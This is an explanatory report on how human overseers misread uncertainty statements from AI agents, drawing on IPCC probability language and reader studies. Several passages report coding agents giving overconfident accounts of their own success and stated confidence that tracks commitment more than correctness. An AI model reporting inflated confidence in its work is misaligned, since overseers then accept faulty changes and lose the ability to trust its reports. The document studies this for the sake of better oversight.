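# How human overseers misread AI uncertainty reports, with lessons from climate assessment language

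## What is an uncertainty report, and what counts as misreading one?

An uncertainty report is any statement, in words, numbers or graphics, of how likely a claim or an output is to be right. Weather services, doctors and intelligence analysts have long issued them, and AI systems now attach them to answers and finished code. An overseer is a person who receives these reports and must decide whether to accept, check or reject an AI system's output, or must judge the system itself. Overseers often take a report to mean something other than what was intended.

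A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands on its own. Suppose one finishes a change to a company's login service and reports to its supervisor that the change is "very likely" safe. The supervisor can put the change live immediately or pay an engineer to review it first. There are four steps from the model to that choice: the model assigns a probability, it expresses a probability in its message, the supervisor infers a probability from the message, and the supervisor decides. Even if the model assigns 92% and uses "very likely" to mean 92%, the supervisor may infer a different number, and 92% may itself be wrong.

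Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a similar case, also a repair to a login service. An agent that had only read the code put the chance of success at 72%. A second agent, watching the work in progress, put it at 78%. A reviewer of the finished patch gave 92%, and a reviewer told to look for bugs gave 85%, but the patch failed.

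### Where the errors enter

Saying that a model "holds" a probability is shorthand. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability a model assigns to the option it picks. On open questions, they sample several answers and see how far these agree, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. All of these are proxies for AI confidence, the probability of being right that a system holds or states. The probability it holds can itself be wrong. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four leading models repeatedly through 50 software repair tasks. The most common failure was that a model produced a plausible patch on all five runs of a task, but none passed the tests because it had misunderstood the problem in the same way each time. This accounted for 80% of the failing runs of Meta's Llama 4 and 68% of those of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anyone who gauged confidence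 by agreement between runs would have found high confidence in these wrong patches.

A model can hold a good deal of information about its own success that its output does not convey. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of three small open coding models. For the largest model on database tasks, the better classifier scored a successful run above a failed one 84% of the time, compared with 62% for the probabilities of the model's output words and 50% for guessing. However, the model could not necessarily put into words what a trained classifier can extract.

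Asking a model how confident it is reveals little about the probability it assigns to its answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to those answers. When both measures were averaged over whole tasks, their correlation was a moderate 0.48. Question by question, which is how a supervisor makes decisions, the correlation averaged only 0.135, partly because the ratings cluster near the top of the scale, where they don't distinguish between answers.

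A model's stated confidence may not be an attempt to estimate the probability that its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), four models answered questions, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. The ratings predicted that choice substantially better than they predicted whether the answer was correct.

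People leave out uncertainty at this step too. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describe the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. An official review later found that the dossier left out, or failed to make clear, the warnings about the limits of the intelligence that the secret assessments behind it had contained. Uncertainty in an agent's report can presumably be lost in the same way when a second system condenses the report for a manager.

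Supervisors then interpret the report, and one may read "very likely" as 97% while another reads it as 75%. They may also judge the answer more by the prose around it than by the odds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.46, while the person reading its explanation gives it 0.95.

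Finally, a supervisor can read 92% correctly and still choose badly, perhaps because 92% feels like a good exam mark. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, distinguish this failure from failing to extract the information. In their example, a person sees a temperature forecast and must decide whether to salt a parking lot. Salting unnecessarily costs 10 and leaving the lot unsalted in a freeze costs 100, so salting is worthwhile once the chance of freezing exceeds roughly one in ten. Someone who doesn't salt at 16% may have misread the chart, or may have read it correctly and set the threshold for salting too high. To tell which, an experiment has to ask people what probability they read from the chart as well as what they decided.

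### Calibration

A sender is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true. Of 100 claims stated at 80%, 80 should be true. The figures below are invented, and the last column shows overconfidence.

| Stated probability | Number of claims | True claims, calibrated sender | True claims, overconfident sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 62 |
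| 95% | 100 | 95 | 75 |

Calibration is a property of a set of claims. If the login change fails after a report of 92%, that alone does not show the report was wrong, since 8 in 100 such changes should fail. Calibration is also specific to the event being predicted. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) notes that, in software that reads invoices and bank statements, a score that is well calibrated for single pieces of text is not automatically a calibrated probability that the whole document is right. Similarly, a supervisor who reads "very likely safe" would want to know whether "safe" means that the tests pass or that no customer gets locked out.

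Real agents are often poorly calibrated. Kaddour and colleagues tested agents on 100 difficult repair tasks. When reviewing finished patches, agents using GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73% of the time on average, but the true rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These were frontier models at the start of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. A supervisor who took the 73% at face value would have been misinformed by 38 percentage points but would not have misread the report, so the sender has to fix the error.

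Calibrated reports can also be unhelpful. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time could report 35% on every task and be calibrated, but its reports wouldn't help anyone pick which patches to check. Something similar happened when Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT reviewer's estimates afterward. The calibration error nearly vanished, but rescaling of this kind doesn't change the ranking of the patches, and the reviewer had ranked a good patch above a bad one only 58% of the time.

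Even a sender that is both calibrated and discerning can be misread, because neither property depends on how the reader interprets its statements. Calibration compares statements with outcomes. If an agent says "very likely" about changes that turn out to be safe 92% of the time, its use of the phrase is perfectly calibrated. But a supervisor who takes the phrase to mean 75% can't see the agent's record, and can't tell from the phrase alone that the agent meant 92%.

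### The forms a report can take

The agent could have expressed its 92% in several ways. It used a probability phrase, which is one or more words that stand for a probability. Such phrases are easy to produce but loose in meaning. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people take "possible" to cover anything from 17% to 89%. An author can also tie a phrase to a fixed range of probabilities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, does with "very likely".

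A point number is a single figure, such as "92%", and it sometimes looks more exact than it should. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners treat multiples of five as approximate, so they take "92%" as more precise than "90%", even if the sender had no better grounds for it. They also report that speakers have long tended to prefer words and listeners numbers, although speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis lean towards numbers when a misunderstanding could do serious harm.

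A range, such as "between 88% and 95%", shows that the probability is itself a rough estimate. A frequency counts cases, as in "of 100 changes like this one, 92 are safe". It is a natural frequency when the count reflects the base rate (how common the thing is overall), as in "of 114 flagged answers, 16 are wrong".

None of these forms shows how good the evidence is. An agent might arrive at 92% after running every test the company has, or after glancing at the code. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which is doubt about the fact itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the knowledge behind it. "Very likely" on its own expresses only direct uncertainty.

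### When a misreading does harm

Whether the supervisor should check the change depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the change is right, c the cost of checking it, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Accepting the change unchecked costs nothing if it is right and L if it is wrong, which averages out at (1 − p)L. Checking costs c every time and, to keep things simple, catches every error. So the supervisor should check when

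(1 − p)L > c, or equivalently when p < 1 − c/L.

Weather forecasters have used the same reasoning for about a century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922 and says that protection is worthwhile when the probability of the bad event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. Here, the bad event is a faulty change.

With c = 10 and L = 200, the threshold is 1 − 10/200, or 0.95. The agent means 92%, which falls below it, so the supervisor ought to check. Going unchecked would cost 0.08 × 200 = 16 on average and the check costs 10. Three supervisors receive the same two words:

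| Supervisor hears | Distance from 92% | Loss the supervisor expects if unchecked | Action | True average cost | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0 points | 16 | Checks | 10 | 0 |
| 97% | 5 points | 6 | Accepts | 16 | 6 |
| 75% | 17 points | 50 | Checks | 10 | 0 |

The supervisor who hears 97% loses 6 on average (16 − 10), while the one who hears 75% acts correctly despite misjudging the agent's meaning by more than three times as much.

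In general, a misreading causes a loss only if it carries the reader across the threshold. The average loss is then L multiplied by the gap between the intended probability and the threshold, which here is 200 × 0.03 = 6. It doesn't matter how far past the threshold the reader lands, so hearing 99% would also lose 6 on average. Misreadings that lead the reader to skip a check can do more harm than those that prompt a needless one. With these figures, a needless check wastes at most 10, while approving an unchecked change that has an even chance of being wrong loses 90 more on average than checking it would.

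The threshold depends on the reader, though, and the agent usually does not know it. Richardson lists ratios of cost to loss from studies of actual weather decisions, including 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A supervisor with the road-gritter's ratio has a threshold of 0.875 and should accept a change reported at 92% without checking it. The effects of the two misreadings are then reversed. Reading 92% as 97% does no harm, but reading it as 75% leads the supervisor to make a check that isn't worthwhile.

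The rule assumes that p is calibrated and that the overseer cares only about average cost, with no extra weight on rare disasters. It also assumes that checks are perfect, which *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* does not. If a reviewed item still has a chance r of being wrong, review is worthwhile only when p < 1 − r − c/L. If the engineer who checks the login change has a 4% chance of leaving it faulty, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.91, so the check is no longer worthwhile at 92%.

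Researchers call the two ways of getting the decision wrong over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines them in the usual way, over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what people do, whereas trust is an attitude. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces them to the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation that Parasuraman and Riley described in 1997.

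These definitions have a flaw, which is that they judge the decision by how things turned out. A supervisor who accepts a change with a true 97% chance of being right, and meets the unlucky 3%, has made no mistake. One who accepts at 92% and gets away with it has. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that the usual definition leads to contradictions in practice. In several experiments, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they leaned on it too little. Yet when the experimenters counted errors, most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition books as leaning too much. The remedy in their framework is to compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. In that spirit, overreliance is accepting AI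 output that should have been rejected or checked, given what the overseer could know at the time, and underreliance is rejecting output that should have been accepted. (A needless check is the milder form of underreliance.)

Guo and colleagues also measure the error by lost payoff rather than by how far people's rate of accepting advice departs from the ideal rate. They point out that if the human and the AI are equally uninformed, every acceptance rate yields the same payoff, so even a large departure loses no payoff.

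Misreading can be measured by the distance between the probability the sender intended and the one the reader took away, and by the loss from the decision that followed. An experiment that asks people what number "very likely" means to them measures only the distance. A new format could halve that distance without changing any decision, if all the readers were already on the correct side of their thresholds for acting. Another format could shift readers by only two or three points and save a good deal of money, if the threshold lies between their old and new readings.

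## How do climate assessments turn probabilities into words?

In 1951 US intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed that "almost certain" should mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" 75%, give or take about 12, with similar definitions for less likely outcomes. Many colleagues disliked tying prose to numbers, and the scheme did not catch on at the time. The IPCC later built a similar scheme and has kept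 it through several assessments.

### The likelihood scale

The IPCC's current guidance comes from a note it gave its authors in 2010. The note's scale for how probable something is, here called IPCC likelihood, has seven main terms. The table lists them alongside the probability ranges from the physical science volume of the third assessment (2001).

| Term | Range in 2001 | Range since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
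| Virtually certain | above 99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not (in 2001, "medium likelihood") | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% | 0–1% |

Authors can also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%.

In 2001 the ranges did not overlap. Now every range above the middle one runs up to 100%, so "likely" covers everything that "very likely" covers. An author who gives a finding a 97% chance can call it "likely" without breaking any rule. The word therefore means only that the probability is at least 66%. A reader who takes it as an estimate of around 75% has misunderstood the definition, even though the author may have had 75% in mind. The change also makes excessive caution harder to detect. If 99% of the findings that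 authors called "likely" proved true, a reader could conclude under the 2001 ranges that the authors had been underconfident, but not under the present ones.

The lowest term on the scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both a one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-million chance. For the same disaster, the expected loss is ten thousand times larger at the first probability than at the second. This difference matters when AI developers describe large risks in words.

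A reader who knows the ranges may still be unable to use them to make a decision. "Very likely" covers 90–100%, which includes probabilities above and below the 95% threshold in the login example. A supervisor with the road-gritter's threshold of 87.5% can decide from the phrase alone, because the whole range is above that threshold.

The IPCC lists the probability range for each term separately from the text, usually in a footnote or a box near the front. The sentences themselves contain only the italicized terms. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014), a commentary by Jon Turney on the impacts volume of the fifth assessment, criticizes that volume's summary for policymakers for not giving numbers with its terms, although research had already found that readers translate such words into widely different figures.

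### The confidence scale

A second IPCC scale, confidence, rates the quality and consistency of the evidence behind a finding. Authors judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They then combine the two judgments into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. The guidance note shows the combinations as a grid of nine cells in which confidence rises towards the corner for robust evidence and high agreement. It does not assign a level to each cell, so authors must decide which level fits "robust evidence, medium agreement", for example. In van der Bles and colleagues' terms, IPCC likelihood expresses direct uncertainty and IPCC confidence expresses indirect uncertainty.

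Authors should choose a scale based on how much they know. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the note's rules. If scientists understand a process poorly, authors should describe only the evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they should give a confidence level where they can. If they can work out a probability, they should give a likelihood, but only when their confidence is high or very high. They need not state that confidence, so "likely" on its own implies at least high confidence.

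The IPCC's sixth assessment, the latest completed, combined the scales in its 2021 estimate of climate sensitivity, which is how far the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The "very likely" range was 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower figure and medium confidence in the upper. "Very likely" means the true value has at least a 90% chance of lying between the two. The confidence ratings mean that the authors had better evidence against values below 2°C than against values above 5°C.

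Someone planning sea defenses would care most about the upper figure, and might reasonably ask how much "medium confidence" adds to the chance of exceeding it. The scheme provides no way to work this out, because the 2010 note says confidence should not be read as a probability. The medium rating is also hard to reconcile with the rule that a likelihood needs high confidence.

### Why the IPCC uses words

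Climate assessments put probabilities into words partly to avoid false precision. A climate model can produce a probability to several decimal places, but the figure depends on the model's simplifications. An IPCC author interviewed for *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) called this "spurious precision". A broad term lets authors report a probability without suggesting that they know it to the nearest percentage point.

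Words also help authors with different estimates agree on a sentence. If three of them put the probability of a finding at 70%, 80% and 95%, all three can accept "likely", whereas a single number would force them to argue or take an average. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, similarly describes the formal language as a protective form of hedging and an alternative to statements of fact on which scientists might take decades to agree. But the reader can't tell from "likely" whether all three authors estimated 70% or their estimates differed widely.

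Governments also negotiate the wording, since their delegates must approve each summary for policymakers line by line. According to *Uncertainty*, at the 2021 session on the physical science volume, Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to calling a cause "dominant" because the word was not part of the calibrated vocabulary, and preferred "main". Germany's delegates asked why it was only "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface. The chapter treats some of these interventions as stalling tactics.

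### How the scheme reached its present form

The IPCC has three working groups, on physical science (I), impacts and adaptation (II) and mitigation (III). In the first assessment, only Working Group I used uncertainty language, and it stayed close to the probabilities familiar to modelers. Working Group II added verbal confidence statements in the second assessment. Before the third, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance, but only Working Groups I and II adopted it, and chapter teams interpreted it differently. For the fourth assessment, a four-page guidance note covered all three groups but let each choose among several approaches.

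In the fourth assessment, confidence levels had numbers too. "High confidence" meant about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct, so it was hard to distinguish from "likely". That assessment also contained an error about how soon Himalayan glaciers might disappear. The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, later reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended that all three working groups use the evidence and agreement scale that Working Group III already had. The 2010 note then gave the groups a single scheme and removed the numbers from the confidence levels.

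The IPCC left the note unchanged for the sixth assessment so that its findings would be comparable with those of the fifth. Janzwood observes that this was the first major assessment in over 20 years to begin without a revision of the framework.

The IPCC appointed 664 authors for the seventh assessment in August 2025, and outside experts reviewed Working Group I's first draft between August and October 2026. In October, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when the reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

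It is less clear what instructions these authors have about uncertainty, because the IPCC does not appear to have published a successor to the 2010 note. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a workshop held in February, still cites that note as the basis for confidence statements, and slides from the IPCC (2026) workshop list "confidence language" among the requirements of an assessment. The 2010 scheme therefore seems to remain in force. However, members of the workshop's steering committee wrote the briefing, and the IPCC did not endorse it. Newer guidance could also exist unpublished, since some guidance circulates internally.

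The same briefing states that AI systems cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings, because the ratings need human judgment about the quality of evidence, and that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. This overconfidence is a reason to check a model's ratings against experts' ratings, but it does not rule out a model matching them.

### How specialists apply it

Janzwood counted the calibrated terms in three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming (2018), on land (2019) and on the oceans and ice (2019), and interviewed 14 people who had written or overseen the two later ones. Confidence levels made up 79.4%, 93.6% and 98.5% of the uncertainty terms in the three summaries for policymakers. Likelihood terms made up only 6.4% in the summary of the 1.5°C report. In that report's chapters, 71% of the likelihood terms came from a single chapter, which had 42% of the report's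 authors from Working Group I, the physical science group. Whether readers get a probability seems to depend partly on the discipline of a chapter's authors, although physical scientists also have more quantitative evidence to work with.

The summaries also leave out most of the weak findings. Low-certainty terms were fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summaries. One author imagined governments complaining, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." Leaving out weak findings is a sensible use of limited space, but someone who reads only the summary will think the field is more settled than the chapters show.

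Authors even disagreed about what a likelihood statement means. The report on oceans and ice found that Arctic sea ice had "very likely" shrunk in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. "Very likely" could express the authors' overall judgment that the claim has at least a 90% chance of being true. It could also give the result of a particular statistical analysis, which the authors might trust more or less. Most interviewees leaned towards the second view, but one considered "very confident" and "very likely" practically equivalent. On the second view, a reader who doubts the analysis should act on a probability below 90%.

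In a plainer lapse, a chapter of the land report stated that large shifts in crops "will likely be necessary," although "likely" was not meant to convey a probability range. Several interviewees blamed such lapses on lack of time, and some teams added the uncertainty terms only after writing the text. However, only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on a Working Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the authors who use likelihood terms most.

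In 2018, Kause and colleagues tested experts' understanding more directly with an online survey of people contributing to the sixth assessment and its special reports. Of the physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. The figure for physical scientists comes from only 16 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

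The experts then gave the range of probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high or medium confidence. They saw every pair both on its own and in a sentence from an IPCC report. An answer counted as accurate if it fell entirely within the range in the guidance note, so 70–80% was accurate for "likely" but 60–90% was not.

| Phrase and confidence level | Answers within the official range |
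|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Many of these respondents were writing the reports at the time, and at best half of their answers matched the official definition. Experts who identified with several disciplines did better than those who identified with one. Of the single-discipline experts, 29% got none of the eight answers right.

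Lowering the confidence level from high to medium made the ranges wider and pulled both ends towards 50%. Under the note this is a mistake, because "likely" means 66–100% whatever the confidence level. But it is a natural mistake, since many people would move an 80% estimate towards even odds before betting on it if the evidence behind it were shaky. The experts seem to have merged likelihood and confidence into a single judgment, which the IPCC had tried to prevent by putting them on separate scales.

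### Proposals for revision

Mach and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the IPCC use fewer scales by dropping the confidence scale and merging evidence and agreement into five levels of scientific understanding. Helgeson and colleagues proposed in 2018 to keep confidence but clarify its role by attaching it to the probability range itself, with wider ranges earning higher confidence. Authors might then have high confidence that a probability lies between 80% and 100%, but only medium confidence that it lies between 90% and 95%. Kause and colleagues point out that their experts instead gave wider ranges when they were less confident. The two practices are compatible, since weak evidence is a good reason to widen a range until one can be confident in it, but readers would have to learn which practice the authors were following.

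Janzwood proposes more modest changes. The guidance would make clear that a likelihood implies high confidence in the analysis behind it, but not necessarily in the finding. Each chapter team would set and publish its rules for turning evidence and agreement into confidence levels, and an extra review editor would check the wording.

In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch and colleagues (2026) recommend deriving confidence statements about the effects of climate policies from systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by a stated method. Such statements often come from expert judgment that nobody else can retrace. The IPCC had asked for similar recommendations in its *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025).

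Even with better ratings, a reader who sees "likely" in a sentence would still have to find out what it means. Kause and colleagues recommend printing the numerical range beside the phrase. Other researchers have tested this format on the public in many countries.

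## Do readers understand the climate phrases, and do added numbers help?

Two years after the IPCC first tied its likelihood terms to fixed ranges, Patt and Schrag (2003) warned in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* that readers would interpret the terms differently. People usually choose a probability word partly by how bad the event would be, but the IPCC's scale ignores severity. The researchers tested this idea on 152 science students at Boston University. Half played television forecasters, who knew that an event had a 10% chance and had to pick an IPCC term for it. The other half played viewers, who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and had to pick an IPCC range. The event was a hurricane striking Boston for some students and a few early snow flurries for others.

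The forecasters tended to choose stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow, although both had the same 10% chance. The viewers, however, most often answered 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the chance of serious events and that listeners expect this and discount it, so listeners end up with roughly the right estimate. The IPCC's scale stops authors from exaggerating, but readers who don't know this will keep discounting and will underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes in particular.

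Patt and Schrag also explain why these errors don't cancel out. Suppose the hurricane would do $10 million of damage and the snow $10,000, and each has a 10% chance. The expected losses are $1 million and $1,000. A reader who takes the hurricane's chance as 5% and the snow's as 15% expects to lose $500,000 and $1,500. This reader underestimates the total by almost half, because the estimate is $500,000 too low for the hurricane and only $500 too high for the snow.

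The experiment shows that severity changes how people read a phrase, but it doesn't show that the viewers were wrong, because "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" spans two of the IPCC's ranges and both common answers fit it. In *Communicating uncertainty*, Patt and Dessai (2005) added a survey of climate change experts and concluded that the IPCC's approach still left room for biased and inconsistent responses. Patt and Schrag advised scientists to give the range along with the word whenever they could.

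### The Illinois experiment

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested that advice on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, who were aged 18 to 71 and 60% of whom were students. Each read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" each appeared in three sentences, and "more likely than not" in one. For each sentence, the readers used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the report's authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

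One group had no guide to the phrases. A second group saw the IPCC's translation table, which lists the range for each phrase separately from the text, and could reopen it at any time with a click. The other two groups read a combined format, with the numbers beside the phrase in the sentence. One of these groups saw the official ranges, and the other saw narrower ranges within them, five percentage points wide for the two "very" phrases and ten for the rest.

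Readers' interpretations were regressive, meaning closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentence gave no numbers, the median best estimate for "very likely" was 86%, and a quarter of readers put it below 70%. The median was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10%. When the sentence included numbers, the medians were 90% for "very likely", 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely".

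Budescu and colleagues report that the share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41% when the sentence contained numbers. Charts in the same paper show a fall of the same size for the four main phrases, from an average of 59% to 47%. The 53% and 41% figures are probably lower because they also count "more likely than not", which readers found easier. Both comparisons combine readers who had the translation table with readers who had no guide, so the table below uses the chart figures for each group separately.

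| Phrase | Outside the range, no guide | Outside the range, translation table | Outside the range, combined format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 79% | 67% | 60% |
| Unlikely | 55% | 43% | 36% |
| Likely | 46% | 46% | 37% |
| Very likely | 75% | 58% | 53% |
| Average | 64% | 54% | 47% |

Compared with no guide, the translation table reduced the errors by about 10 points and the combined format by about 17. The combined format beat the table by only 7 points, and with 67 readers in one group and 91 in the other, some of that difference could be chance. The table helped less with the ranges people gave. Averaged over the four phrases, 6% of readers with no guide gave a range that fell entirely inside the official one, compared with 14% of readers with the table.

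Some of these errors may come from the test itself. To get three sentences for each phrase, the researchers replaced "likely" or "very likely" with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" in four sentences, and some of the results were double negatives. One read that it was very unlikely that heat waves would not continue to become more frequent. A reader who lost track of the negatives might have given the chance of more heat waves, which is high. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so this probably isn't the main explanation. The scoring was also strict, because it averaged each reader's three answers for a phrase. Someone who took "very unlikely" as 5%, 5% and 40% averaged about 17% and counted as outside the range.

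Readers in the two combined groups used the numbers. When they gave ranges for what the authors meant by "very likely", the median width was 23 points for those who saw the official range and 11 points for those who saw a five-point range. The narrower range did not make readers' best estimates noticeably more accurate, as 55% fell inside the official ranges, compared with 53% for readers who saw the official range.

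### Repeats in the United States and abroad

In 2012 the same researchers published a version with a nationally representative sample of Americans, and the results were worse. According to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), only 21% of best estimates in the 2012 study fell inside the official ranges when readers had no guide, compared with 19% with the translation table and 30% with the combined format. The average reading of "unlikely" was 44%, only ten points below the 54% average for "likely". Readings also varied with people's politics and their views on climate change, but the combined format helped regardless of those views.

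The largest test, in 2014, collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016) summarizes it in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for an IPCC meeting on communication. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, two for each of the four main phrases. Half of the design used the phrases as the IPCC prints them, with the translation table available. The other half used the combined format, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table below gives the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range. It also gives the chance that a random number between 0 and 100 would fall inside that range, which equals the range's width.

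| Phrase | Official range | Random guess | Translation table | Combined format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 10% | 19% | 37% |
| Average | | 22% | 27% | 40% |

With the translation table, readers did only slightly better than random guessing. Their readings clustered towards the middle of the scale, so they weren't answering at random, but the official definitions had little influence on how they read the phrases. The combined format raised the average by about 13 points and roughly doubled the success rate for the two "very" phrases, where the IPCC's definitions differ most from ordinary use.

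Even so, 60% of the estimates were outside the range when the range was printed in the sentence. For "very likely (greater than 90%)", the figure was 63%. These readers did not have to remember or look up a definition. Budescu suggested to Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the science news site SciDev.Net, that some readers could not entirely suppress their own views about how likely the events were, although the researchers had stressed that they were not asking for those views. Others may have skipped the numbers in brackets.

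Budescu reports the same improvement in every sample and language. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the combined format also brought readings in different countries and languages closer together. A translation of "very likely" may be stronger or weaker than the English, whereas "greater than 90%" needs little translation.

The 2014 comparison was partly between numbers that people saw and numbers that they didn't, because the translation table was behind a link. Wintle and colleagues note that participants opened it only about one time in eight. In the Illinois experiment, the researchers showed the table to everyone in the table group, which may be why it helped there. Most readers of a real report probably behave more like the people in the 2014 study, because few would turn back to a footnote each time they read "likely".

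### Redefining the words

If readers won't adopt the IPCC's definitions, the IPCC could redefine its phrases to match how readers understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, worked out what those definitions would be. They used answers from about 350 Americans in the 2014 study, who had also given a lowest, best and highest value for each phrase outside the context of a sentence.

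Ho and colleagues turned these answers into ranges in two ways. The peak value method uses only the best estimates. It plots how many people chose each number for each phrase, and sets the boundary between two neighboring phrases where their curves cross. The membership function method also uses the lowest and highest values. It scores how well each number fits a phrase for each person. The score rises from 0 at the person's lowest value to 1 at their best estimate, then falls back to 0 at their highest value. If someone thinks "likely" runs from 50% to 90%, with a best estimate of 70%, then 60% scores (60 − 50)/(70 − 50), or 0.5. The method averages the scores over everyone and assigns each number to the phrase with the highest average score.

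| Phrase | IPCC range | Peak value method | Membership function method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 65–100% | 75–100% |

Ho and colleagues checked the new ranges against the British and Australian samples. These people had read the phrases in IPCC sentences, with the IPCC's table available, and had never seen the new ranges. In Britain, 27% of best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges, compared with 44% inside the peak value ranges and 50% inside the membership function ranges. The Australian figures were 25%, 41% and 45%. The article's text gives lower averages of 40% and 43% for the two methods, and Budescu's later summary gives about 40%, against 26% for the IPCC's ranges. On this measure, redefining the words helped about as much as adding the official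 numbers to the sentences had in the 2014 study.

The new ranges would make the phrases less useful, though. "Very likely" would begin at 65% or 75% instead of 90%, so in the login example, the supervisor with the road-gritter's threshold of 87.5% could no longer decide from the phrase alone. "Likely" would also include events with a 45% chance, which are more likely not to happen. The ranges are this wide partly because only four phrases had to cover the whole scale, and the full set of seven would give narrower ranges. But the extreme phrases would still need wider ranges to match ordinary use, since readers don't reserve "very likely" for probabilities above 90%.

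The same article reports a test of the approach on professional intelligence analysts. The US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence each have an official list of phrases and ranges, and the ranges differ for every phrase. "Very likely" means 80–95% in the American list and 75–85% in the British one. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each phrase. They built new ranges from these ratings and tested them on 27 British analysts. The membership function ranges matched 79% of the British analysts' judgments, compared with 53% for the American list and 56% for their own list.

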